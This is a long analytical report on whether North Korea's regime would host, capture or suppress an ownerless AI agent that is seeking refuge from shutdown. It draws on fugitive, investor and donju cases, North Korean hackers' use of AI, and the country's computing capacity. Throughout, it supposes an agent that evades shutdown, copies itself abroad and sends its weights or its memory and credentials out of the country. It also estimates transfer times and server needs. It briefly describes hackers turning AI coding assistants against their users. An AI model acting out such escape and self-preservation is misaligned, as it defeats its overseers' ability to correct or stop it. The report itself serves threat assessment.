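The methods of control that work on software all depend on possessing the machine it runs on, which makes the state more likely to capture an agent than to host it. To host an agent, officers would have to hold its machine without reading its keys or altering its code, even though they could. They show little such restraint with their own workers, taking almost all of their pay.

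The state does, however, leave workers 10 to 20 per cent of their earnings, presumably because people who kept nothing would work badly or run away. Out of greed, it might show the same restraint towards an agent that earned well when left alone and stopped earning when officers interfered. But officers could easily test this by tampering with a spare copy first.

### The foreigners it cannot command

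The regime also relies on many people outside its control, which is the best evidence against the picture so far. It usually has to convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money before spending it, and foreigners do much of that work. The hackers pass the coins through several currencies and mixing services, then send dollar-pegged tokens to a private broker, usually in China. The broker keeps a cut and separately supplies the equivalent in cash or a bank deposit. The deposit often goes to an account that North Koreans control under a Chinese name.

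If the regime sends the tokens first, the broker could keep them. The regime could hardly sue him, and it cannot hold his family hostage in Pyongyang.

Pyongyang deals with other criminals on similar terms, and evidently has no objection in principle to doing business with people who take no orders from it. A North Korean hacking group called Moonstone Sleet has leased ransomware since February 2025 from Qilin, a gang based in Russia. In 2024 North Korean hackers tried to sell stolen data to another Russian-speaking gang. Foreigners also help the IT workers. *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that the October 2026 sanctions covered eight North Koreans and two Russians.

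The state limits how much money it can lose through any one trader or broker. North Koreans who sell cryptocurrency directly to other traders split large sums into smaller, staggered transactions. By April 2025, a broker in Hong Kong had helped to cash out more than $100 million of the roughly $1.46 billion stolen from Bybit, or about 7 per cent. A broker in Russia handled at least $60 million, some of it from Bybit. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) believes the hackers had converted all the Bybit money by September 2025, so they must have spread the work widely.

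Working relationships can nevertheless last for years. MSMT links one Chinese trader's wallets to thefts in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and says that two employees of a Shenzhen company helped North Korean hackers plan thefts between 2020 and 2022. In Cambodia, a North Korean with close ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau regularly met at least one official of the payment firm Huione Pay in person. So "short dealings" fits the individual payments better than the relationships. Trust can build up over many small transactions, each of which the regime could afford to lose.

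The regime can also replace its partners. Cambodia's central bank declined to renew Huione Pay's licence, and in October 2025 the US Treasury cut the company's parent group off from the American financial system. Greig (2026) reports in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* that Argentina has opened an investigation into a woman accused of laundering IT workers' pay and has frozen assets, while Pakistan has brought a case against an alleged forger. These actions have not stopped the flow of money, and after the Bybit theft North Korea turned more to Russian intermediaries.

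All the brokers MSMT names work abroad, in places such as Shenzhen and Hong Kong. They see wallet addresses and bank accounts, and perhaps meet a North Korean representative. They do not get an office in Pyongyang, access to a state network or a chance to talk to other North Koreans. A broker who turned out to be an informer could expose some transactions, but he could not observe the system from inside.

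An ownerless agent abroad could fit into this trade with little change in policy. It might convert tokens for a commission, sell stolen passwords or rent out hacking tools. The regime could begin with a small payment and increase the amounts if the agent proved reliable, as it could with a human broker. It might not know whether the broker was a person. RUSI expects sanctions evaders to keep needing intermediaries in the short term, with AI making the work faster. It also sees networks of agents beginning to manage whole schemes without direct human intervention.

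This evidence comes mostly from North Korea's opponents. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes the report as drawing on government submissions, private-sector intelligence and open sources. For many details, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) cites only unpublished information from a member government. Pyongyang rejects the team's findings on overseas labour and calls it a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*, 2026). The evidence that the brokers exist is fairly strong, since investigators can trace many of the payments on public ledgers. Claims about how managers treat workers are harder to check. The record also covers only the brokers investigators have found, so it may understate how far the regime trusts its most careful partners.

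Even so, the difference between the two groups probably does not depend on who was caught. The regime gives its own workers a place in the system and takes almost everything they earn. It lets foreign brokers keep their independence and their commission, but deals with them abroad. An agent seeking a haven would be asking to have the brokers' independence while inside the country. Neither group has that, so the better comparison is with the fugitives, investors and traders who operated in North Korea with some independence.

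## How the regime has treated fugitives, foreign investors and independent earners

North Korea has sheltered some foreigners for half a century and let some private businesses run for two decades, but it has rarely given anyone both protection and independence for long. The fugitives it protected ended up working under its orders. The businesses that had some freedom lost most of it once they stopped paying or the regime thought it no longer needed them.

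### Fugitives

On 31 March 1970 nine members of Japan's Red Army Faction, a revolutionary group, hijacked a Japan Airlines jet and forced the crew to fly to Pyongyang. They wanted military training so that they could go home and start an uprising. The regime gave them asylum but did not help them start one. It housed them in a compound outside the capital and taught them Kim Il Sung's doctrine until they professed it. The journalist Koji Takazawa, an old associate who visited them many times, concluded that officials found them Japanese wives and used the group for secret work in Europe. Japanese police want one hijacker and two of the wives over the disappearance of three young Japanese in Europe in the early 1980s. The group denies any involvement.

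Pyongyang protected the hijackers from arrest by refusing to hand them over, although for years the US State Department cited their presence among its reasons for listing North Korea as a sponsor of terrorism. Four of the nine were still there in 2020. The regime will evidently protect a fugitive from outsiders even when doing so causes it some harm. But it never left these men alone, which a haven would also require.

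The four American soldiers who crossed from South Korea in the 1960s had less to offer than the hijackers. Private James Dresnok walked across in 1962 to escape a court martial, and Sergeant Charles Jenkins followed in 1965 because he feared being sent to Vietnam. They were useful mainly as propaganda. Jenkins wrote in his memoir that minders made the four men study Kim Il Sung's works for about ten hours a day, and that the Soviet embassy turned them away when they asked for asylum in 1966. Later they taught English and played American villains in a spy serial. The regime let Jenkins's wife, whom its agents had abducted from Japan, go home in 2002, and let Jenkins leave in 2004. Dresnok stayed until he died in 2016. He told a British film crew that he had no wish to leave, but the interview took place in Pyongyang, where he may not have been free to speak openly.

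Private Travis King ran across the border into North Korea during a tour in July 2023, when the US Army was sending him home to face disciplinary action. State media reported that he wanted refuge in North Korea or a third country, but the regime expelled him through China after 71 days. Most likely he knew nothing useful, and a defector was worth less as propaganda than in 1965. The regime might also refuse to keep an AI agent whose only appeal was that Washington wanted it shut down.

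### A director and an actress put to work

North Korean agents abducted the South Korean actress Choi Eun-hee from Hong Kong in January 1978, and her former husband, the director Shin Sang-ok, about six months later. Kim Jong Il, who oversaw the country's film industry, wanted better films than his own directors were making. Shin twice tried to escape and spent about four years in prison. In 1983 Kim reunited the couple and gave Shin a studio, a generous budget and more freedom to choose his subjects than local directors had. Shin made seven films in under three years, including the monster film *Pulgasari*, and Choi won the best actress prize at the Moscow film festival.

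Kim wanted Shin's judgement as well as his labour, and he could not get Shin's judgement by keeping him in a cell. As Shin and Choi gained his trust, he let them travel to promote their work. In March 1986, on a trip to Vienna, they escaped their minders and reached the American embassy. Most of this story comes from the couple, and Pyongyang maintained that they had come to North Korea willingly. But they had secretly recorded Kim talking about why he wanted them, which makes their version much more believable.

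Officers who captured an AI agent would face a similar trade-off, because the network connection it needed to earn money might also let it copy itself out of the country. They would lose less than Kim did, though, because they would still have the copy on their server.

### Foreign investors

The South Korean conglomerate Hyundai began tours to Mount Kumgang, a scenic area just north of the border, in November 1998. It promised the regime $942 million over about six years for exclusive rights. Too few tourists came to cover the payments, and in 2001 the two sides switched to a fee per visitor. Hyundai ran the resort itself, behind fences that kept its guests away from local people. In 1999 the North enforced that separation by holding a tourist for six days, accusing her of encouraging a guide to defect. Even so, nearly two million people visited in ten years.

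The regime largely left the Mount Kumgang resort alone while it brought in money. In July 2008 a North Korean soldier shot dead a tourist who had strayed into a military area, and Seoul suspended the tours. The regime waited almost two years for them to resume. In 2010 it confiscated the South Korean government's buildings at the resort and froze the private ones, and in 2011 it expelled the last South Korean staff. Kim Jong Un ordered the removal of the South's facilities in 2019. Of the foreign cases, this is the closest to hosting an AI agent, because an agent kept in a guarded server room with only foreign customers would resemble the resort.

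The Egyptian company Orascom worked much closer to ordinary North Koreans. It owned 75 per cent of the mobile network Koryolink and the communications ministry owned the rest, according to North Korea Tech's *Orascom has 'lost control' of Koryolink*. The network opened in December 2008 and reached about 3 million subscribers. Orascom's head, Naguib Sawiris, was also involved in banking and a hotel there, and Euromoney's *Orascom* pictures him with Kim Jong Il and Jang Song Thaek. Koryolink earned around $270 million before taxes and depreciation in 2014, on revenue of $344 million, according to a press article in North Korean Economy Watch's *Orascom (OTMT) loses control of KoryoLink* (2015). Its margin of 78 per cent was higher than most phone companies'.

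Capacity Media cited local reports that the authorities had blocked Orascom's remittances and that the company had invested about $200 million without any return. The profit was also worth much less than it looked, because the official exchange rate was then around 100 won to the dollar, while the market rate, according to BTI, was around 8,000. If the whole $270 million was in won and the accounts used the official rate, it would have bought about $3.4 million on the market. Because the regime could decide which exchange rate Orascom got, it did not have to confiscate anything.

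The state also set up a rival carrier, Byol. *Orascom Suffers Static In North Korean Venture*, an article reposted by Wildcats and Black Sheep, reports that the two sides discussed a merger, but Pyongyang indicated it would not give Orascom management control of the combined company. In November 2015 Orascom announced it had lost control of Koryolink and took the business off its balance sheet.

Gulf News' *Orascom Telecom says North Korea sanctions impact control of subsidiary* reports that Orascom instead blamed sanctions, which hindered currency transfers and its talks with the regulator. According to SAMENA Council's *Industry Updates*, the company also changed its accounts partly to make the merger easier. Sanctions must have made it harder to move the profits, but they do not explain why the state started a competitor or insisted on managing the merged company. Sawiris may also have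 lost a patron when the regime executed Jang in 2013, though nothing establishes a link.

The economist Raymond Vernon called this kind of reversal the "obsolescing bargain". A foreign company has leverage over the host government until it has built the mine or the network, and then the government has leverage over the company. Orascom kept its leverage for about six years. An AI agent could lose its leverage in one night if everything it had to offer was in files that officers could copy. It would keep it longer if its value depended on customers and accounts abroad, as Hyundai's value depended on tourists whom only the South could send.

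### The uncle with his own economy

Jang Song Thaek had more freedom than any other earner in these cases. Through his department in the ruling party, he controlled much of the export trade in coal and seafood. He was Kim Jong Un's uncle by marriage, and Kim Jong Il had appointed him to help the younger Kim take over, according to CSIS's *The Demise of Jang Song Thaek*. On 8 December 2013 the party stripped him of every post, and four days later a military tribunal had him executed.

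North Korean Economy Watch's *Jang Song-thaek purge* reproduces the charges that state media published. The tribunal accused Jang of plotting a coup and of turning his department into a "little kingdom" that nobody dared touch. It also accused him of running a secret organisation that took money from a bank to buy precious metals, and of spending at least 4.6 million euros from hidden funds in 2009. According to the confession attributed to him, he planned to become premier when the economy collapsed and spend what he had hoarded on improving living standards, so that people would cheer for him.

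The confession is weak evidence of a plot, but it indicates what the regime feared about private money. Outside accounts also emphasise Jang's businesses. Kim Sung Chull's *Jang Song-Thaek's Fall in North Korea* (2014) attributes the execution to competition between groups for economic interests, after Jang's expansion had threatened the military and weakened the cabinet. South Korea's intelligence chief told lawmakers that Kim Jong Un ordered a correction over the coal trade and that officials loyal to Jang did not immediately obey. In a less certain account, which the New York Times pieced together from South Korean and American officials, about 150 soldiers came to take back a fishing ground. Jang's men told them that Jang would have to approve the handover, and drove them off in a gun battle.

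Jang had held secret money for years before this. The euros date from 2009, when Kim Jong Il was still alive, and North Korea's ambassador in London said that the party had forgiven Jang several times. But by late 2013, if these accounts are right, his people had refused a direct order from the leader. An agent that declined an instruction from Pyongyang would be doing the same, without Jang's family ties to the leader.

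The regime killed Jang but gave the income he controlled to others instead of closing his businesses. Kim Sung Chull notes that the military regained its fishing rights, and the Chosun Ilbo reported that another senior official took over agencies that bring in foreign currency. Even the ambassador to China, a close aide of Jang's, kept his job at the time.

In July 2026 the regime purged Pak Hui Chol, a senior political officer in the army. He had taken large bribes and created "special illusions" about himself, according to the state news agency's report in The Korea Times' *NK leader denounces corruption in military at rare meeting* (2026). Jang's judges had made almost the same complaint about illusions. Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader stresses "principle, uprightness" at meeting addressing corruption* (2026) adds that Pak had enriched himself through his power over appointments. Park (2026),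 in *A purge among North Korean generals*, interprets the purge as a way of reminding generals with growing economic roles who holds power. Corruption is so common in North Korea that it rarely explains a purge by itself, and having a personal following seems to be more dangerous.

### The donju

The private financiers called *donju*, or "masters of money", are the best evidence that the regime can tolerate independent earners. They emerged after the famine of the 1990s, when state rations failed and people had to trade to eat. ASIAPRESS describes how they spread from trade into mining, fishing, transport and property. In the late 2000s, a large private network dealt in South Korean films, which the regime had always feared, and in clothes copied from them. Smugglers would bring in a new film on memory cards. Clothing distributors picked out the actors' outfits, had copies sewn by state workers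 who had bought time off, and sold them across the country while others sold the film.

The donju, North Korea's rich merchants, supplied the cash that the state lacked. Because North Koreans avoid the state banks, the donju lend, exchange and transfer money, and they finance both state and private firms. *The Changing Role of Entrepreneurs in Kim Jong Un's North Korea*, from the National Committee on North Korea, traces their rise from small smugglers to financiers of Kim's development plans. VOA reports that they put money into state construction projects and that the regime tolerated them because it was short of funds.

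Larger donju work under cover of the state. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report* (2026), a state agency hires the investor as a public employee and provides a business licence, labour, premises and political protection, while the investor brings money and expertise. The same deal would come very close to hosting an AI agent if the agency provided servers and electricity instead of premises and labour, and it would not require a new kind of institution. But the donju have no legal rights to what they own, so the regime can take it whenever it likes, and inspectors use that threat to collect bribes.

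The regime has tried to break the donju before and failed. In November 2009 it replaced every 100 won with one new won and limited how much old money each household could exchange, which wiped out savings held in cash. BTI notes that between early 2010 and late 2012 the price of a dollar rose from under 1,000 won to about 9,000, and the price of a kilogram of rice rose from about 500 won to more than 6,500. The regime then became much more permissive toward markets, which BTI counts as a rare case of it learning from a failed policy. It left the donju alone for most of the next decade because attacking them had hurt it badly.

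### How the state took the trade back

The donju's decline began with outside events. After the UN tightened sanctions in 2017, North Korean exports to China fell from $1.72 billion that year to $213 million in 2018, and traders who depended on them went bankrupt. In January 2020 the government closed the border to keep out COVID-19. Imports from China dropped from $2.57 billion in 2019 to about $490 million in 2020, according to Jeon and Kang (2025). One defector told them about coastal donju who had spent tens of thousands of dollars on Chinese scallop seed and then could not export the harvest.

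The state used the closure to take over their business. In mid-2020, officials began moving grain sales from the markets into state-run shops. ASIAPRESS says the aim was a monopoly on staple foods that would bring in profits and give the state control over people's food. In August 2023, the government banned foreign currency, private hiring and most dealings outside state control, with death as the maximum penalty. Informants told ASIAPRESS (2025) that the goal was to "kill the donju". Hong and Kang (2026) report that a ban on privately made clothing took effect in February 2026, and that the authorities fine violators and confiscate their equipment.

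In August 2023, the month of the decree, ASIAPRESS's informants estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of the donju had probably collapsed, though they could not have counted them. Given that timing, most of the damage must have come before the decree, from sanctions, the closed border and the first market controls. The decree is therefore better evidence of the regime's intentions than of why the donju collapsed.

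Foreign trade fell by 73.4 per cent in 2020, to $863 million, according to BTI, yet the regime tightened its grip that year. This is evidence against the idea that a poor regime will shelter anyone who earns. Ordinary people have borne the losses from the tighter control. The 2024 harvest was only about 1 per cent smaller than the year before, and experts cited in The Korea Daily's *North Koreans say soaring rice prices 'scarier than U.S. weapons'* blame the state's takeover of distribution for the sharp rise in rice prices. By May 2026 rice cost 5.2 times as much as two years earlier, according to Jones, who also blames the weak currency. The leadership might be less willing to accept such losses if they came out of its own foreign currency.

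The state has not eliminated private trade either. A South Korean think tank counted 414 official markets in 2022, one fewer than in 2016. 38 North's *Beyond State Control* (2025) reports that traders there now face plainclothes inspectors, permit checks and searches of their bags and phones. Some have moved to back alleys or deliver by bicycle. ASIAPRESS (2025) notes that the grain law still lets farms and citizens sell a surplus in some circumstances. Reporters disagree about how well the controls work. Daily NK reported in August 2026 that some state grain shops effectively ran on bribes, while ASIAPRESS (2026) reported that strict management kept the donju out of them. ASIAPRESS's informants live mainly in the north, so both could be right about different places.

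The donju who survived have joined the state. Jeon and Kang (2025) describe a factory in the border city of Hyesan that had no money to make hoes, and farms that could not pay for them until the harvest. Donju ordered and financed the hoes at 1,200 won each and supplied them to the farms for 2,800 won, payable in crops in the autumn, a gain of 133 per cent in about six months. Both the factory and the farms met their state plans. Jeon and Kang's informant knew of no donju in the area who was not registered with a state enterprise. Many donju are relatives of officials, and some hold posts as managers.

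These new donju still choose their deals and keep their profits, so the regime has not fully captured them, but it has made them take posts that it can withdraw. The policy looks likely to last. 38 North's *From Recovery to Development* (2026) finds that the five-year plan announced in February 2026 keeps some market mechanisms but puts them under tighter party control. Kim has called for more creativity from enterprises, while the party newspaper demands that they obey the leadership's instructions unconditionally.

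### Sorting the cases

| Response | Case | What the outsider kept | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Mount Kumgang resort, 1998–2008 | Management of the resort | Seoul stopped the tours and the regime seized the property |
| Host | Donju, until about 2020 | Their money and choice of business, with no legal rights | Many collapsed |
| Host, on tighter terms | Registered donju, since about 2020 | Profits, as long as they hold a state post | Continuing |
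| Host, then partial capture | Koryolink, 2008–2015 | A majority stake, but not the use of the profits | Orascom lost control and the network carried on |
| Capture | Red Army Faction hijackers, since 1970 | Safety from arrest | Four still there in 2020 |
| Capture | Jenkins and Dresnok | A home and a living | Jenkins left in 2004; Dresnok died there in 2016 |
| Capture | Shin and Choi, 1978–1986 | Some choice over their films | They escaped |
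| Suppress | Jang Song Thaek, 2013 | Nothing | Execution; others took over his businesses |
| Suppress | Unregistered traders, since about 2020 | Whatever they can hide | Fines, confiscation and, on paper, death |
| Suppress, mildly | Travis King, 2023 | His freedom from North Korea, though not from the US Army | Expulsion after 71 days |
| Arm's-length dealing | Foreign launderers | Independence and a commission | Continuing |

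The regime let businesses operate because they did work it could not easily have done itself. Hyundai could bring tourists, and the donju could move food and credit around the country after the state's own system had stopped doing so. The regime captured individuals, such as fugitives and an abducted director, who had nothing outside the country that it needed and no reason to expect better terms.

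These arrangements also lasted longer than the regime's reputation would suggest: about seven years for Koryolink, ten for Mount Kumgang and around twenty for the donju. Most ended badly, but that may matter less to an AI agent seeking a haven than to an investor. A company that loses its hotels after ten years has made a poor investment, but an agent could make a great many copies of itself in one year and might not care what happened to the server afterwards.

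The businesses still had less independence than the word "host" implies. All needed officials' permission to continue, and none is known to have refused a direct order and stayed in business. Jang's people apparently did refuse one, and he was dead within weeks. The donju bribed officials to ignore their activities, but the bribes didn't give them the right to refuse orders.

The table has few cases, and they usually became known when something went wrong. A foreigner who has lived quietly in Pyongyang on good terms with the regime would not appear in it, nor would an earner whom the secret police got rid of without an announcement. The regime may therefore have treated some people better, and others worse, than the table suggests.

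A more serious limit is that the regime could hold, starve or frighten everyone in these cases. It left the donju alone for two decades partly because it could ruin them quickly, as it did with the currency reform. Hyundai and Orascom could not take their hotels and network with them if they left. The regime has never had to decide whether to tolerate a guest that could leave as easily as an AI agent with copies abroad.

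## What North Korea does with AI now and what computing power it has

North Korean hackers and IT workers already use AI to steal money and get jobs, and people still decide what the AI works on. If the regime can get most of the same work from programs that take orders, it has less reason to bargain with an ownerless agent that doesn't.

### AI in the hacking groups

Microsoft tracks North Korean hacking groups under names ending in "Sleet". Its *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published in late October, describes groups expanding their use of AI to varying degrees. It ranks eight of them on a four-stage scale, which IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarises.

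| Stage | Groups | Examples of AI use, known or likely |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging (experiments only) | None | |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet | Possible AI-generated voice and video |
| Accelerating | Diamond, Onyx, Pearl and Sapphire Sleet | Mass-produced phishing documents; better malware; fake telecom companies with invented staff |
| Operationalized (AI throughout the workflow) | Jade, Coral and Jasper Sleet | Fake recruiters; tampering with private code libraries; CVs and interview answers for IT workers |

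In one week of June 2026, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three fake companies, each with its own web domains and social media profiles. Human staff could also have done this, but it would probably have taken them more than a week.

The most concrete evidence is a set of more than 100 lure files, documents written to trick the recipient into opening something harmful. Onyx Sleet made them in August and September 2026 for a phishing campaign against South Koreans. According to the file data, dozens appeared within minutes. A simple template could produce files that fast, so the details tailored to each target matter as much as the speed. For several other groups, Microsoft inferred AI use from faster or more polished work. The ranking is probably broadly right, but each group's exact place on it is a judgement.

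Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet have also begun to use ARTEX, an open-source program for testing network security. A user sets a goal, and AI agents choose and carry out the steps. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, reports that ARTEX came out in July and that Microsoft saw the two North Korean groups using it in late October. Chinese state groups use it as well. The Chinese researcher who wrote ARTEX withdrew the source code in October, but other developers had already copied it.

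ARTEX is the closest thing to a self-directed agent that North Korean hackers are known to have used. It chooses its own methods, but a person chooses the target and can stop it, so it is a commanded agent as this report uses the term. According to Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), the groups use it to speed up work they already did. Microsoft's overall finding in October was that humans still direct North Korean operations, which have not become fully autonomous.

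A suspected North Korean group has also exploited other people's AI coding assistants to distribute malware in several intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe, according to Google's findings in Reddy (2026), *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*. A coding assistant normally works for the programmer who installed it. Making one serve an intruder is a small, temporary form of capture, and the group evidently did not need the assistant's agreement to do it.

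North Korean IT workers rely on AI to get hired. 38 North describes one who copied live subtitles from a job interview into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in him the same day, all offering work in AI development. Some IT workers have permission to steal their employers' technology, so these jobs can bring in AI know-how as well as wages.

### Tools no foreign company can switch off

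Most commercial AI models run on their developer's computers, so the developer can see what customers ask and can close their accounts. OpenAI has closed accounts belonging to North Korean users, and a hacking group that depended on such a service could suddenly lose access. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) notes that a North Korean propaganda outlet showed scholars learning about ChatGPT soon after OpenAI's ban.

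In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, a state hacking group that mainly gathers intelligence, had set up software for running language models on machines it controlled. AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) lists three such programs (Ollama, GPT4All and Msty) and a document search system that lets a model answer questions about a collection of files. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) adds that these tools can work offline. Genians concluded that the group used the system to analyse stolen documents and automate parts of its attacks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities*.

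The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* interprets this as a deliberate attempt to avoid companies that log activity and screen for abuse. That is plausible, though any spy agency would hesitate to upload stolen files to an American company, whatever it thought about controlling its AI tools. Kimsuky also had Cursor, a commercial coding tool, on the same infrastructure. The group seems willing to use foreign services for ordinary programming while it keeps secret material at home. For its most important work, it wants tools that nobody else can watch or switch off. An ownerless agent with copies abroad would not meet that requirement, because Kimsuky could not know what the agent told others.

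The discovery is not evidence of much computing power, because all three programs can run on an ordinary desktop computer if the model is small. Genians did not publicly establish which models Kimsuky ran or where the machines were. The machines could have been rented servers in another country.

Microsoft places Kimsuky, which it calls Emerald Sleet, lowest of the eight groups on its scale, yet Genians caught Kimsuky building its own AI system. The two firms may have seen different parts of the group's work. But an outside company can detect little of a model that runs offline, so Microsoft may be placing too low the groups that hide their AI best.

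### A chatbot, laboratories and weapons

An exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026 included a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, built by Kim Il Sung University's AI institute and a local software company. An analysis by 38 North found that the underlying model was more likely an American or Chinese open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than an original North Korean one (Reuters, carried by Dunya News in *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition*, 2026). North Korea nevertheless calls it "our style generative AI model" (quoted in Morales, *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, 2026).

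The television footage appeared to show a classifier, a program that sorts questions, checking each query before it reached the model. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026) says users may ask only about science and technology. *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an on-screen warning that the user alone is responsible for any malicious use.

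The authorities approved a foreign model, even though such a model almost certainly contains forbidden knowledge, once engineers had put a filter in front of it and a state institute had taken charge. This largely settles the doubt left by the censorship laws, and an ownerless agent's foreign training would therefore not rule it out. However, the approval sets no precedent for a model that nobody controls, because the institute can alter, restrict and turn off the model it was given.

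38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) traces the country's AI research to Eunbyul, a 1998 program that plays the board game Go. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted 161 North Korean publications from 2017 to 2023, which ranked the country 145th of 160. The count left out North Korea's domestic journals, so it mostly measures contact with foreign researchers.

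The Reconnaissance General Bureau has its own unit, Research Center 227. 38 North reports that such units are appearing near the universities that train hackers, apparently to combine skills learned abroad with work at home. Engineers in these units would probably examine any ownerless agent that turned up. 38 North describes North Korea as an opportunist that prefers to adapt other people's software, often with few changes. Capturing an agent would involve roughly the same kind of work.

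In The Moscow Times (2025), the director of the university's AI institute said that it was sending students and researchers to Russia and elsewhere for training, but that sanctions were a serious obstacle. In October 2026, the North Korean and Russian education chiefs agreed to expand AI exchanges, as Sokolin (2026) reports in *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*.

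The army also wants AI. According to Daily NK's *From drones to nukes, North Korea pushes AI military modernization plan*, the General Staff ordered every service to plan AI-based combat systems before the party congress of early 2026, and the congress then endorsed the policy. North Korea made several announcements about military AI in October 2026. State media reported a test of a torpedo equipped with AI, according to Sokolin's *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo* (2026). Aviation Week's *North Korea Claims 'AI-Enabled' Hypersonic Missile Capability* (2026) covers a missile said to use AI to change its path at low altitude. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reports that Kim demanded "absolute superiority" in drones.

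These are mostly the regime's own claims about its weapons, and a self-steering torpedo needs only a small chip. They are weak evidence of whether the regime would trust a general-purpose agent. Khang Vu, a political scientist at Boston College, argues in The Diplomat that military AI would suit a strategy that already delegates some authority to launch nuclear weapons. Vu also warns in *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026) that it could start a war by accident. A weapon controlled by AI would still attack for the regime and at targets chosen in advance, like the automatic strike in the nuclear law.

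### Chips, electricity and cables

Vu doubts that North Korea can build advanced AI. Despite some smuggling, export controls keep it from buying enough of the graphics chips that AI needs, and its electricity output in 2024 was only 4.2 per cent of South Korea's. The Human Rights Foundation found that most of the AI hardware in use in North Korea dates from 2016 to 2018, and that some of it is secondhand chips smuggled in. A defector who worked as a programmer said in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* that the main challenges were international exchange, internet access and powerful hardware.

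These obstacles matter most for training, which means creating a model from enormous amounts of data. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips working together for months. A host or captor would only need to run a finished model, which takes far fewer chips.

North Korea's network is also vulnerable because its known fixed links to the global internet run through only two carriers, China Unicom and Russia's TransTeleCom, which opened its route in 2017. China and Russia could each cut or monitor a link without entering the country. Wired reported in 2022 that an American hacker, working alone from his home, had repeatedly knocked North Korea's few public websites offline after North Korean spies targeted him.

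A North Korean haven would therefore protect an AI agent's machine much better than its business. The agent could keep running in a guarded room but lose its connection to its customers, wallet and copies abroad. State hackers reduce this risk by working from China and Russia, where an agent would have no haven.

The amount of data is less of a problem, because an agent that writes emails or code sends mostly text. Moving the model itself is harder. One terabyte, which is 1,000 gigabytes, would take about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second:

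$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{10^{8}\ \text{bits per second}} = 80{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

Officers watching the link would have plenty of time to notice an agent copying its weights out. But an agent running on an open-weight model would not need to send them. A copy abroad could download the same weights from a public site, so the agent would have to send only its instructions, memory and passwords, which might fit in a single email.

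### One server, a hundred or ten thousand

A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. For an agent using such a model to answer quickly, the whole model should fit in the memory of the chips that run it.

Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip that went on sale in 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The number of chips needed is:

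$$\left\lceil \frac{1{,}000}{141} \right\rceil = 8$$

A standard server also has eight chips, with a total of 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 128 for the tasks in progress. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. The rest of the server brings the maximum to about 10 kilowatts, and cooling might raise that to 15.

South Korea generates roughly 600 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Vu's figure of 4.2 per cent of that would give North Korea about 25 terawatt-hours, an average supply of nearly 3 gigawatts. The costs below assume $400,000 per server, a guess that includes some extra for smuggling.

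| Servers | Chips | Power | Share of North Korea's electricity | Cost | Could Pyongyang supply them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 15 kilowatts | 0.0005% | $400,000 | Almost certainly |
| 100 | 800 | 1.5 megawatts | 0.05% | $40 million | Perhaps, with a long smuggling effort |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 150 megawatts | 5% | $4 billion | No |

North Korea could easily get and run one server. A diesel generator could power it, and smugglers could bring the chips in a van. The regime could also use older chips. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, came in a version with 32 gigabytes of memory, so 40 of them would hold the model with memory left over. Together they would draw about 12 kilowatts, more than twice as much as the eight H200s. They would be slower, because the work would have to pass between five machines, and engineers would struggle to make current software run on them. But sanctions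 would not stop Pyongyang from running one copy of a very capable model. Engineers can also shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which might halve the number of chips needed but would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

A hundred servers would be harder to obtain because somebody would have to get 800 export-controlled chips past customs. The electricity needed would still be trivial, and the $40 million cost is small compared with what the hackers steal. HRF (2026) notes that North Korea apparently cannot acquire advanced AI chips at all. The regime might find it easier to rent computers abroad under false names, as its hackers already do, but rented computers would not amount to a haven.

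Ten thousand servers are beyond North Korea's means for now. They would take a twentieth of the country's scarce electricity and cost more than the hackers had left from the Binance theft after the early freezes. The country also has no large data centres, according to 38 North's analysis of the chatbot. Vu is right about the electricity if the aim is to train leading models or run them in bulk, but his figure does not rule out a small operation.

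A small operation could still do a lot of work, because many tasks can share one copy of the weights. Assuming each task needs 4 gigabytes of working memory, each server's 128 spare gigabytes would allow about 30 tasks at once. A hundred servers could then run about 3,000, at least twice the number of IT workers that the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found in China. The comparison is loose, since a worker does more than one task and must also pass a video interview. Still, it suggests that 100 servers would be valuable to the regime, and that it would hesitate to give any of them to an agent that kept part of the proceeds.

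North Korea has little computing power for an ownerless agent to expand into. One server would be enough to keep the agent running, but not to run many copies of it.

### A downloaded model that takes orders

The regime can get a capable agent without taking in an ownerless one, because anyone can download an open-weight model. The best of these models are only months behind the leading commercial systems.

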